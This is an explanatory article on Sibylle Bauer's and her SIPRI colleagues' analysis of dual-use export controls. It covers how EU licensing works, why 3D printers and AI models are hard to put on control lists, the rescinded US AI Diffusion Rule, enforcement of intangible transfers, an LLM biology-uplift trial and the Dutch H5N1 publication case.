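# Sibylle Bauer on export controls for emerging technologies and AI

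## How export controls work, and what Bauer has written about them

Export controls are laws that require companies, universities and individuals to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Dual-use controls cover items with both civilian and military uses. Most trade in these items is for everyday civilian purposes. Triethanolamine, for example, can be used to make chemical weapons, but it normally goes into shower gel and toothpaste. Filament winding machines, which wrap fibre round a mould to make light, strong shapes, can make missile parts but mostly make products such as tennis rackets.

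Sibylle Bauer, a German political scientist who has worked on these rules for two decades, gave both examples in her half of Stewart and Bauer (2015), *Dual use export controls*, a study for the European Parliament. She used them to explain why governments license this trade instead of banning it. Only a very small share of the trade goes to a weapons programme or an embargoed army, and officials have to find that share without delaying the rest.

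The meaning of "dual-use" is not fully settled. EU law, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, counts software and technology as dual-use items alongside goods. Bauer pointed out in 2015 that nuclear specialists use the term for a different distinction, between nuclear and non-nuclear uses, and that a proposal then under discussion would have extended it to surveillance tools for police and intelligence agencies.

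### Bauer's posts and texts

Bauer joined the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, in 2003. According to her SIPRI staff biography, *Dr Sibylle Bauer*, she used to manage the institute's Dual-use and Arms Trade Control Programme and is now Director of Studies for armament and disarmament. She became director on 1 October 2016, according to WorldECR's *Talking export controls with Dr. Sibylle Bauer* (2017). In that role she oversees SIPRI's work on emerging technologies. Under her, Vincent Boulanin directs the programme on AI and Mark Bromley directs the one on dual-use trade.

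She also chairs the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a group of six institutes that coordinates a network of European think tanks. Herrera (2023) listed her as chair at its conference that year, and she still held the post when she closed the conference of 9–10 November 2026, according to SIPRI (2026).

Bauer has spent much of her career training governments. In 2004 the European Parliament started a pilot project to help other countries build export control systems, and SIPRI carried it out in 2005–06. The EU programme that grew from it expanded from four countries to nearly thirty by 2015, which made it the world's second largest, after the American one. Her writing reflects this experience, with a lot of attention to customs officers, licensing staff and whom they can call for technical advice.

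On 17 June 2015 Bauer spoke at a European Parliament workshop on reforming the EU's export controls, held for the trade committee and the subcommittee on security and defence. In the resulting study, Ian Stewart of King's College London wrote the part describing the existing system, and Bauer wrote the part on the European Commission's options for changing it. She was wary of harmonisation for its own sake, because common procedures will not fix differences in licensing that come from governments' different foreign policies. She also warned against exaggerating how fast technology changes, since key items for making nuclear and chemical weapons have been around for decades.

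Bauer co-wrote two later works. *The Dual-Use Export Control Policy Review* (Bauer and Bromley, March 2016) returned to the EU reform. *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019) examined how biotechnology combines with 3D printing, AI and robotics, and its findings on AI belong to all three authors. SIPRI's press release for the report, *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019), attributes a separate statement to each author. Boulanin said that AI could help to make a biological agent more transmissible or virulent. Kolja Brockmann, the lead author, said that each of the three technologies could make biological weapons easier to produce and more dangerous. Bauer said that treaty structures and the arrangements inside ministries "do not correspond to today's technical realities".

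Most of Bauer's sole-authored writing on AI is in a short essay from July 2020, *New technologies and armament* (Bauer, 2020). She observed that AI dates from the 1950s and has been "emerging" ever since, but that its military use is recent and was made possible by faster computers. She also raised the problems of biased training and of software too complex for anyone to see how it works. The essay presents export control as one example among several arms control tools. Neither it nor any of her other texts named here is a study of AI export controls. SIPRI's biography of her lists no later outside publication.

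### Four regimes and one regulation

The lists of controlled items come from four groups of supplier states, known as export control regimes.

- The Australia Group, begun in 1985, covers materials, software and technology that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), begun in 1987, covers rockets, missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and the parts and know-how for them.
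- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, covers nuclear material and equipment, and also ordinary industrial goods with a nuclear use.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, begun in 1996, covers conventional arms and the dual-use goods behind them, such as lasers, sensors and advanced electronics.

Members of the four regimes make a political promise, not a treaty commitment, to apply common lists and guidelines. They change the lists only by consensus, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. The regimes also have few members. Brockmann and colleagues counted 43 participants in the Australia Group and 35 in the MTCR at the start of 2019, compared with 183 parties to the treaty that bans biological weapons.

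A regime's list therefore binds an exporter only once a government has put it into law. The EU does this through a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The first dates from 1994, and Bauer's texts of 2015 and 2016 discuss a later one, Regulation 428/2009. Regulation 2021/821 replaced it and came into force on 9 September 2021, according to the British government's notice to exporters *NTE 2021/12* (2021). Its Annex I, published as the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), combines the four regimes' lists and adds items from a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. National authorities still issue the licences and enforce the rules.

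Updating the annex used to be slow because the European Parliament had to approve each change. Since 2014 the Commission has had delegated power to update it unless Parliament or the member states object. Bauer thought faster updates mattered outside Europe too, because a growing number of countries model their own lists on the EU's.

In 2015 Bauer wrote that EU governments had been unwilling to add items to the common list unless one of the regimes had already agreed on them, but this has since changed. Russia belongs to three of the four regimes, and because they decide by consensus, it can block changes. Explaining the 2025 update, the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour since its attack on Ukraine for the difficulty of reaching decisions. It added that all the member states, as members of Wassenaar, had accepted further commitments to control additional items. ESU's *Publication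 of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), a note from the University of Liège, explains that the November 2025 list therefore contains items that the regimes could not agree on unanimously. A further update appeared on 19 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software vendor's guide for exporters.

### One export, step by step

Suppose a German firm wants to sell a filament winding machine to a buyer outside the EU. Its staff first classify the machine by comparing its technical specifications with the entries on the list. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and each entry has a code. In 1B001, the 1 stands for special materials, the B for production equipment, and the last three digits show that the entry comes from Wassenaar. Winding machines also appear under 1B101, from the MTCR, and 1B201, from the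 Nuclear Suppliers Group, with slightly different specifications in each entry.

Entry 1B001 applies if the machine coordinates its winding motions in three or more axes and is specially designed for composite structures. The number of axes is easy to check, but a threshold like this can still surprise a firm. Bauer noted that a software upgrade may make an unlisted machine meet the threshold.

The words about design are harder to interpret. Many entries cover an item only if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a stated purpose. An ordinary water pump that happens to work in a rocket does not meet that test, but it would if it were rebuilt to carry rocket propellant. The MTCR annex distinguishes "specially designed" equipment, which has unique properties for a set purpose and no other use, from "designed or modified" equipment, which must suit the purpose but may have other uses.

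If the machine matches an entry, the firm needs a licence. If it matches none, the firm still has to consider who is buying it and why, because of the catch-all control. This is a licence requirement for unlisted items, and EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's official summary of the regulation, gives three main triggers:

- a use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
- a military use in a country under an arms embargo;
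- a use as a component of military items that someone exported from the EU without authorisation.

Bauer and Bromley described two ways the control can apply. Either the authorities tell the exporter that a particular sale needs a licence, or the exporter must notify the authorities because it knows or has reason to believe that the goods are meant for such a use. For example, a simple winding machine below every threshold on the list needs a licence once officials warn the firm that the buyer works for a nuclear weapons programme.

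Bauer likes this mechanism. In the 2020 essay she described it as a way to anticipate technologies that nobody has yet invented or put to military use, without controlling everything that has a widespread civilian use. She suggested that other arms control regimes might copy it, perhaps for autonomous weapons beyond any human control. But in 2015, when discussing a proposed catch-all for surveillance technology, she had warned that firms that cannot tell whether a vague rule covers them may apply for licences just in case, at their own expense and the government's.

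That proposal has since become law in a narrower form. In July 2020 Bauer wrote that EU governments had not yet agreed on end-use controls for human rights abuses. The 2021 regulation introduced such a control for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which need a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

The firm that wants to export the winding machine applies to its national authority, which in Germany is the Federal Office of Economic Affairs and Export Control. For a single sale it would seek an individual licence, which names the item, the destination and the end user. A global licence lets one exporter make many shipments, often to several countries. A general licence is open to any exporter that meets its published conditions.

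The officials then judge the risk. The 2009 regulation required them to take into account "all relevant considerations", including the country's commitments in the regimes, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended end use, and the danger that someone will divert the goods to another user. For this they need people who know what such machines normally cost and who normally buys them, and so can recognize an unusual order.

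The authorities grant or refuse the licence. A refusal goes into an electronic system that other member states can consult, so that the buyer cannot simply try another country. In 2016, though, governments shared little information about the licences they had granted or the violations they had found. Stewart, in his half of the 2015 study, thought that states would continue to decide similar cases differently, because the regulation set no assessment criteria and the authorities did not all have the same intelligence. Bauer and Bromley found that companies were more concerned about how long a licence takes than about refusals.

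Customs officers come last, and their needs are different. Bauer wrote that an officer who has just stopped a lorry wants a rough answer within hours, while a prosecutor needs one that will hold up in court.

### Software, technology and the two exemptions

Besides the machine, the firm might export software or technology. Software on the control list means computer programs, such as the one that steers the winding head. Technology has a narrower meaning in control law than in ordinary speech. It is the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and it takes the form of technical data, such as the design drawings, or technical assistance, such as an engineer teaching the buyer's staff to build the machine.

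In 2015 Bauer described technical assistance as an awkward gap in EU export controls. EU law treated it as a service that involves people crossing borders, so it fell under a separate measure from 2000 instead of the dual-use regulation. Not every member state had put that measure into national law. The 2021 regulation covers technical assistance directly.

The list controls the firm's technology only where it is "required" for a controlled item. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020), an earlier edition of the list, limits that word to the portion of the information peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. The method for coordinating three axes of motion meets that definition, but the wiring plan for the machine's warning lamp does not, even though nobody could build the complete machine without it. Required technology stays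 under control even when the buyer wants it for an unlisted product.

Two exemptions narrow the controls on technology further. The first covers information in the public domain, such as a published textbook on winding composites. Information counts as public if it is available without restrictions on passing it on, and copyright is not treated as such a restriction. The second covers basic scientific research, which is done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not for a practical aim. A laboratory that studies why resin sticks to carbon fibre can share its results with colleagues abroad. If the same laboratory helps a manufacturer design a lighter rocket casing, it is doing applied research and may need a licence. Many projects fall between the two, and in 2015 Bauer listed "basic research" among the terms that still needed clarification.

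## Why it is hard to put 3D printing and AI on a control list

An entry like the one for filament winding machines depends on a figure that is easy to check. It also has to stay relevant, because agreeing on it and putting it into law takes time. In *Bio Plus X*, Brockmann and colleagues argued that 3D printing, AI and robotics develop too quickly for such figures.

They argue first that private companies working mainly for civilian customers lead in all three fields, so governments have less influence than they once had over strategic industries. Governments can fund research or screen foreign investors, but they do not set the direction of the technology. Regulators are therefore always catching up or guessing what will come next, and by the time they settle on a technical limit, products may already exceed it. Exporters suffer too, because a researcher who wants to send a new design abroad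 has to classify it first, and cannot do so with confidence if the list has no clear figure to compare it with.

This is compatible with Bauer's 2015 warning against exaggerating the speed of change, which concerned much older equipment. But the joint argument relies heavily on speed, which is only part of the difficulty. A limit can stay accurate for years and still be of little use if it applies to dental laboratories as well as missile factories.

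### Overlapping lists

Having separate regimes for different kinds of weapon adds to the problem. A laser, a machine tool or a special steel can matter for several kinds, so it may appear on several lists, sometimes with different limits. Discussing such items jointly would make sense, but Brockmann and colleagues reported that proposals to do so had met resistance, mainly because the regimes have different members. Brazil and Iceland, for instance, belonged to the MTCR but not to Wassenaar, as Brockmann noted in *Additive Manufacturing for Missiles and Other Uncrewed Delivery Systems* (2021).

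When one regime relies on another's list, unintended gaps can open. The 2019 report gives the example of lasers inside 3D printers. The lasers may need a licence because of their use in conventional weapons, but the officials who set the limit may not have considered biological weapons.

Technical experts from the MTCR and Wassenaar met in 2018 and compared their assessments of 3D printing, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2024) reported informal contacts with the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group about control lists. But these are exchanges among specialists, and each regime still decides on its own list.

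### Printing missile parts

The most detailed test of the argument is the 3D printing of missile parts, which Bauer had already studied with her colleague Brockmann. In *3D Printing and Missile Technology Controls*, Brockmann and Bauer (2017) asked how far export controls covered it. An earlier version of the paper went to the delegations at the MTCR's annual meeting in Dublin that October.

A typical metal printer spreads a thin layer of powder, melts it in the right places with a laser or an electron beam, and repeats this until the part is complete. The method suits rocket engines because it can build cooling channels inside a solid piece. In 2013 NASA tested a printed engine injector that produced 20,000 pounds of thrust, and a year later the American company Aerojet Rocketdyne tested an entire engine made of printed parts. By 2015 the arms manufacturer Raytheon had made a guided missile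 with 80 per cent of its parts printed.

Brockmann and Bauer were concerned that a 3D printer can replace production equipment that needs a licence, and that a firm can send a data file instead of shipping a part. They did not think that anyone could simply print a missile, because printed metal has small defects that are hard to predict or detect, and most parts still need precise machining afterwards. They expected factories to combine printers with conventional machine tools for some years. A government can try to control the printer, the material that goes into it, and the build file that specifies the part.

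In 2017 the MTCR had no entry for 3D printers. Wassenaar had added one the year before, for machines that print blades and related parts for gas turbine engines by a technique that controls how the metal's crystals form. Brockmann later asked several licensing officials about this entry, and as far as he could learn, nobody had ever used it, because industry had not taken up the technique for that purpose. The entry seems to have been added too early, and Brockmann thought this experience might have made some governments prefer to wait for real examples before agreeing to more.

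Some printers needed a licence because of one of their parts. If a machine combines printing with conventional cutting, the cutting part may be accurate enough to meet the existing entries for machine tools. A listed laser inside a printer can also bring the whole machine under control, depending on national rules. But in December 2017 Wassenaar raised the power threshold for certain lasers from 200 to 500 watts, and a range of advanced metal printers no longer needed a licence. The MTCR had no entry of its own that would have kept them under control.

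The term "specially designed" doesn't help much either. Most printers can make many types of component, so they don't meet the MTCR's strict definition of the term. The most likely exceptions are printers built to order for aerospace customers.

Two governments tried to close the gap:

- In February 2014 Australia proposed that the MTCR control printers that work in a controlled atmosphere and can process listed propellants, metals, ceramics or alloys to more than 98 per cent of their theoretical density, which means with almost no pores.
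- In April 2016 France proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group control printers that melt a bed of powder with a laser or electron beam in a controlled atmosphere, if the build chamber measures more than 20 centimetres in one dimension.

Members rejected both. Australia also took its idea to Wassenaar, which agreed only to return to the subject.

According to Brockmann's 2021 paper, the proposed limits would soon have become obsolete, would have produced a large volume of licence applications, and might have held back innovation and competitiveness. The first objection is about the speed of change, while the others arise because ordinary industry uses the same machines. For example, titanium is used in dental implants as well as aircraft and possibly missiles, so a limit based on the materials a printer can process would also affect medical firms. Brockmann and Bauer found that little about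 a printer shows what it will make, apart from size and, to some degree, precision and finish.

Brockmann and Bauer also foresaw trouble if the regimes acted separately. The Australian proposal used the density of the printed material as its measure, and the French one used the size of the chamber. If each regime had adopted its own measure, a manufacturer would have had to check the same machine against both. They suggested that the regimes talk to each other to avoid repeating a problem that already existed to some extent with computer-controlled cutting machines.

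Brockmann and his SIPRI colleague Robert Kelley argued for a control on machines designed to print solid rocket propellant. Such machines have a much narrower use than metal printers, so they should be easier to define without also restricting civilian industry.

The lists already covered materials more fully than machines, but the entries did not fit printing well. Wassenaar covered many special metals and alloys, including some powders, but its experts had written the limits for older production methods. The MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both listed maraging steel, a very strong steel used in missile structures and in centrifuges that enrich uranium, but not specifically as a powder. Wassenaar did not list it at all. In 2015 France proposed that Wassenaar control alloy powders of a certain particle size and composition, but the members did not adopt this either.

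Brockmann and Bauer were more hopeful about powders than about machines. High-performance printing needs powder with a particular particle size, structure, chemical composition and gas content, and a list can specify all of these. In 2021 Brockmann was more cautious, and thought it inherently difficult to find limits that would separate sensitive powders from common ones and would not soon go out of date. A missile maker might also settle for aluminium powder outside the listed specifications, which could still make working rocket fuel that burns a little less efficiently. Britain had meanwhile used its catch-all control to require licences for some unlisted powders where it had serious concerns.

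Build files do not need their own entry on a control list because they count as technology, and the existing rules already cover a file if it contains information "required" to make a listed part. But governments interpret "required" differently. Brockmann and Bauer found that some states distinguished between a file that gives only the shape of an object and one that also explains how to give it the listed qualities, such as resistance to heat. Other states treated any build file for a listed part as controlled. None of the regimes had issued guidance on the question.

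In practice, the distinction may matter less than it seems. Brockmann pointed out in 2021 that the files a printer processes usually contain both the shape and the settings for the work, so they clearly meet the test if the part is on the list. It is less clear whether a file made by scanning a finished part meets the test, because it records little beyond the shape. Brockmann and Bauer recommended common guidance and thought controls on build files could be among the most effective, provided governments could enforce them.

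### Applying the tests to AI

In *Bio Plus X*, Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin described AI as a general-purpose technology, a wide set of techniques that can add abilities such as image recognition to many kinds of product, including weapons. Nuclear weapon technology, in contrast, is a single identifiable thing. They did not try to draft a control list entry for AI. If a metal printer is hard to define because it can make both implants and engine parts, AI should be even harder to define.

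Kolja Brockmann returned to the subject alone in a 2026 paper for SIPRI. He asked when existing controls apply to AI algorithms, training data and models, which the law may treat as software or technology. Unless the control list describes a program directly, the "specially designed or modified" test applies to software and the "required" test to technology.

To illustrate this reasoning, suppose a firm that makes the guidance system for an anti-ship missile wants a program that recognises warships in radar images.

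The firm begins with a standard deep-learning algorithm, which developers share freely and hospitals also use to analyse X-rays. Brockmann concluded that basic algorithms would in most cases fail the "required" test because they have so many applications. This holds even when the finished model needs a licence.

The training data is harder to classify. Raw radar images do not enable anything in particular. But the firm's staff select the useful ones, label each ship by class and add altered copies to cover bad weather. With each step, the data reflects the intended use more closely. Brockmann suggested looking at this preparation for evidence that a data set enables a listed item to do what the list describes. The labelled warship images could therefore be "required" technology, although the raw images probably are not.

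The finished model is the strongest candidate for control. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned about warships, and the firm built it for a particular weapon, so it could count as software specially designed for the guidance system. Brockmann noted that many arms producers label their own training data or commission their own data sets, which makes such cases easier to decide.

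The case for control under these tests is much weaker if the firm buys an off-the-shelf image-recognition model and installs it with few changes, because nobody designed that model for a missile, even though it may work in one. Brockmann accepted that controls cannot cover all such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The catch-all control might still apply, but for conventional weapons it applies only if the destination is under an arms embargo.

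The lists therefore cover AI mainly through other items. This supports the joint argument for general-purpose models, but the argument is weaker for a model built for a listed weapon, which may need a licence without any new entry. Governments do not all apply the two tests in the same way, and Brockmann recommended that they publish guidance, much as he and Bauer had recommended for build files. A government may be able to define a particular use of AI even if it cannot define AI in general, and Brockmann also suggested new entries at Wassenaar or in the EU for sensitive uses such as facial recognition systems, with technical parameters that would make the related data and models easier to classify.

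### An American threshold for AI models

The United States took a more direct approach in January 2025, when the Department of Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have introduced the first export controls on model weights themselves, according to the law firm Steptoe's note *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. The new list entry was 4E091, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The rule also extended the licence requirements for advanced chips.

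The entry for weights used the amount of computing that went into training a model, regardless of what the model is for, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate this figure for its own model, so the rule addressed the classification problem.

However, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule exempted models whose weights are widely available. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they were above the threshold. Each time someone released a stronger open model, more closed models would have become exempt. The officials who drafted the rule had in effect combined a fixed limit with a moving one, which suggests that they shared the worry that parameters do not last.

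The rule was never tested in practice. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of the US Congress, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

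This history shows that a government can write a technical limit for AI models, but not that the limit would have lasted or that exporters could have worked with it, so it does not refute the joint argument. The limit did not fail for being out of date. The new administration called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and claimed that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The concern about innovation resembles one of the objections to the Australian and French proposals on printers.

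The November 2026 rule controls chips and access to them rather than model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced computing items going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The control therefore depends on the customer as well as the hardware's specifications.

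According to the 2019 report, only access to experts and access to data limit who can make advances in AI. That view is now dated, because American policy depends on a third limit, computing power. Chips are physical goods whose performance a control list can specify.

### The Wassenaar deadlock and the EU's 2025 list

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the regimes have also struggled to agree on controls for reasons that have little to do with technical parameters. A SIPRI yearbook summary reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to Wassenaar's list, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted their own controls. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes talks between the United States and its allies about a "Wassenaar minus one".

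The deadlock is only partial. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reported that members had again updated the lists that year.

Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin blamed the lack of joint discussion on differences in membership between the regimes. The veto is a different obstacle, because it lets one member block a decision within a single regime even when the others have settled the technical details. The three did mention that political differences can keep a regime from covering new technology, but they gave these differences much less weight than they would need today.

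The EU responded with a list that the Commission adopted on 8 September 2025 and that took effect on 15 November. Stratfor's *EU* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, called this the first time the Commission had added items unilaterally. That is true in relation to Wassenaar, but the member states had endorsed the additions, as ESU explains.

The update also incorporated decisions the regimes had made in 2024. It added metal 3D printing systems to the list, along with some of the powders they use, including powders of metals that withstand very high temperatures. It also added quantum computers, chip-making equipment and advanced computing chips.

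For 3D printing, this qualifies the joint argument. Eleven years after Australia's first proposal, European governments had found a description of metal printers that they were willing to put into law, so the technology had delayed a list entry but not prevented one. The list has been in force for a year, which is too short to show whether the description will last. Acting outside the regimes also has a drawback, because if several governments write their own entries for the same printer, exporters may face the conflicting measures that Brockmann and Bauer warned about in 2017.

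The update gives the argument more support in the case of AI, because ESU's summary of the additions includes chips that can run AI models but no algorithms, training data or models.

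## Controlling files, know-how and publications

Metal printers are now on the EU's control list, so customs officers can look for them. A printer's build file, a trained AI model or an engineer's advice can also need a licence, but can be exported without passing through customs. Such exports, which officials call intangible transfers, are routine. In 2016 Bauer and Bromley noted that a large multinational that makes dual-use items makes many of them every day, between its own branches and with its suppliers.

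### How technology leaves without a shipment

Suppose an employee of the German firm that makes winding machines takes the controlled design drawings abroad on a memory stick. This is the easiest case for the authorities because there is an object to find. Even so, Bauer and Bromley (2019), in *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, thought a random check was extremely unlikely to succeed. Officers would have to stop that particular traveller, look through the files and recognise the controlled technology. Realistically, they would need a tip from an intelligence service or a planned operation with a specialist on hand.

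If the employee emails the drawings, there is nothing to inspect at the border. The authorities could see the message only by intercepting it, and EU states differ enormously in their legal powers and technical ability to do that. Otherwise, the authorities depend on records the firm has kept, such as old emails, log files, invoices and help-desk reports.

Cloud storage also leaves log files, but it is less clear what an investigator should look for in them. The firm may upload the drawings to a server in one country, and a colleague may open them in another. Bauer and Bromley found that EU governments had different answers, or no clear answer, on whether uploading or downloading counts as an export, whether the location of the server or of the person downloading matters, and whether the user or the cloud company needs the licence.

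Biologists can also send data to a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. Brockmann and colleagues reported that these services required customers to belong to a company or university, so nobody could use them entirely anonymously. But the orders go to the laboratory company, so a government has to rely on the company to check its customers and keep records.

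People also carry knowledge with them, so some governments screen visa applications from foreign researchers. Authorities can read conference programmes, but they cannot observe what a speaker explains after a lecture or what a visiting researcher learns in the lab. They therefore rely on universities to know the rules and on researchers to recognise controlled technology in their own work.

An engineer who travels to train a buyer's staff may carry no documents, though the trip may leave a contract and a payment that auditors can find later. The dual-use rules began covering this kind of help in 2021, but that did not make it easier to detect.

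### Audits and prosecutions

Much of the enforcement therefore has to happen on the exporter's premises. Auditors can review many past exports at once, whereas a customs officer stops one consignment. Bauer and Bromley recommended audits for this reason, and because audits reveal honest mistakes while a firm can still correct its procedures.

Bauer and Bromley found that audits were weak in practice. Few countries had auditors who specialised in export control law. Intangible transfers are hard to audit because there is no customs declaration, only a specialist can classify the data, and companies exchange so much of it. Germany and the Netherlands had experts in digital forensics, but they suggested that other countries might have to borrow such experts from investigations into tax evasion or money laundering. Auditors also tend to visit firms that export goods, while much of the sensitive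 knowledge is in universities. In *Bio Plus X*, Bauer and her other co-authors similarly judged that record-keeping rules, audits and forensics were less commonly applied than the controls on physical goods, and often weaker.

As of December 2019, Bauer and Bromley knew of no case in which an EU country had prosecuted anyone for an unlicensed intangible transfer. This doesn't show that such transfers were rare, since the same weaknesses prevent both detection and prosecution.

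Even cases about physical goods are slow, and they often begin with a clue that investigators might not have if the export were an emailed file. Spanish investigators became interested in Fluval, which shipped valves to Iran through front companies, because it was submitting fewer export requests. The Dutch intelligence service provided the lead on Euroturbine, a supplier of gas turbine parts. The government had refused the firm licences for Iran and in February 2009 used the catch-all control to stop the exports, but the firm sent the parts through shell companies in five other countries. The authorities arrested its director and two employees in 2010, but the trial began only in 2018. The court fined the company €500,000 and sentenced the director to twelve months in prison, eleven of them suspended.

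Euroturbine's defence challenged the legality of the catch-all control and lost. But cases under this control are rare because, as Bauer and Bromley explained, prosecutors may have to prove that the official warning reached the company, that a particular person there saw it, and that its wording was precise enough. The warning also applies only in the country that issued it, so a firm can try exporting from another member state. Bauer's praise for the control in her 2020 essay needs qualifying, because her joint research seven months earlier had found it particularly hard to enforce in court.

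In SIPRI's *WMD-related Dual-use Trade Control Offences in the European Union* (2013), which she wrote alone, Bauer had already described prosecutions in this field as challenging.

### What a file is worth without the skill to use it

If governments cannot reliably stop a file from being shared, a lot depends on what the recipient can do with it. Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin thought recipients could often do less than people feared because they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot get from written instructions.

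Their first example was 3D printing. Someone has to adapt the build file to a particular machine, choose the settings, operate and clean the printer, remove the supports and finish the surface. An error at any stage can ruin the part. They made a similar argument about biology. Software might suggest how to make a disease agent more dangerous, but turning the suggestion into a weapon would still take a laboratory and considerable expertise, which most terrorist groups lack. They concluded that 3D printing, AI and robotics simplify only some steps, and warned against exaggerating the risk.

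They did not regard this barrier as permanent, because robots already reduce the need for trained laboratory staff and further advances could make the work much simpler. If they are right that skill matters more than files, the most important transfers are made by visiting researchers and travelling engineers, and these are the hardest for export control authorities to observe.

An AI model that answers questions during an experiment might supply some of the missing skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers assigned 153 novices to two groups, one with access to large language models and the other with the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented a complete laboratory procedure.

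The models made no measurable difference to the main result. Of the participants who had them, 5.2 per cent completed the procedure, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with the models and 55 per cent without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

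This supports the point about tacit knowledge, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. The participants with models also tended to get further through the individual steps, and models have become much more capable since then. The trial also didn't test how much models can help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may lack only the information.

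### The Dutch bird flu case

The researchers got approval from an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security before publishing the trial. In 2012 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had to get permission from his government.

Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam found that a modified H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin did similar work. In 2011 Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Charatsis describes what happened next from the point of view of export control.

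The Dutch licensing authority told Fouchier that his manuscript contained controlled technology and that he needed an export licence to publish it. He refused at first, vowing in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, an American news report from April 2012, that his team would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript". He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest on 24 April and received the licence three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

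Fouchier's side then went to court to establish that the government should not have demanded a licence. Both parties agreed that the EU's control list covered the virus and related technology, but they disagreed about the two exemptions.

Fouchier argued that the work was basic research, because he wanted to understand the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. The Dutch foreign ministry replied that the overall aim might be fundamental, but the individual experiments had practical objectives. Fouchier also argued that the work belonged to the public domain, since he had used published methods and existing knowledge. The ministry accepted that the methods were known but said the team's steps and results were new, citing the journal's decision to publish them.

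On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the ministry on both points. It held that courts should interpret the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In its view, showing how the virus could become transmissible between mammals was a practical goal, and the team's choices had led to new results. The judges accepted that licensing could delay science but gave security priority. Fouchier also objected that no other EU country would have required a licence, but the judges dismissed this as hypothetical. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would now also need a permit.

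That precedent lasted less than two years. On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding whether either exemption applied. It held that the district court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his licence without conditions and had lost only legal fees, so a ruling could not improve his position. In 2019 Bauer and Bromley still cited the Haarlem judgment as a sign that Dutch law requires a narrow reading of the basic-research exemption, but an annulled ruling is too weak to support that claim.

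The American government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity instead of using export controls. In late 2011 the board recommended that both teams leave out details that someone could misuse. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 disagreed. They thought that partial publication was unworkable and that the full results would help countries prepare for a pandemic. In March the board reconsidered and recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and, by twelve votes to six, publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications.

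Brockmann and colleagues cautioned that the two governments may have acted differently partly because the two teams' research and papers differed. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the American board reviewed Fouchier's paper too. Charatsis pointed to a difference in the law, since American rules exempt "fundamental research", which includes applied research if the scientists are free to publish the results. He found this test odd, because a company may keep harmless results secret while a university publishes dangerous ones. The test is at least easier to apply than one based on the researchers' purpose.

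### Academic freedom and the limits of basic research

In 2016, Bauer and Bromley presented the H5N1 dispute as an example of a wider problem. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects academic freedom, and some academics argued that export controls were restricting what they could study and publish. EU countries also had no common understanding of "basic scientific research" or "public domain", so the same project might need a licence in one country and not in another.

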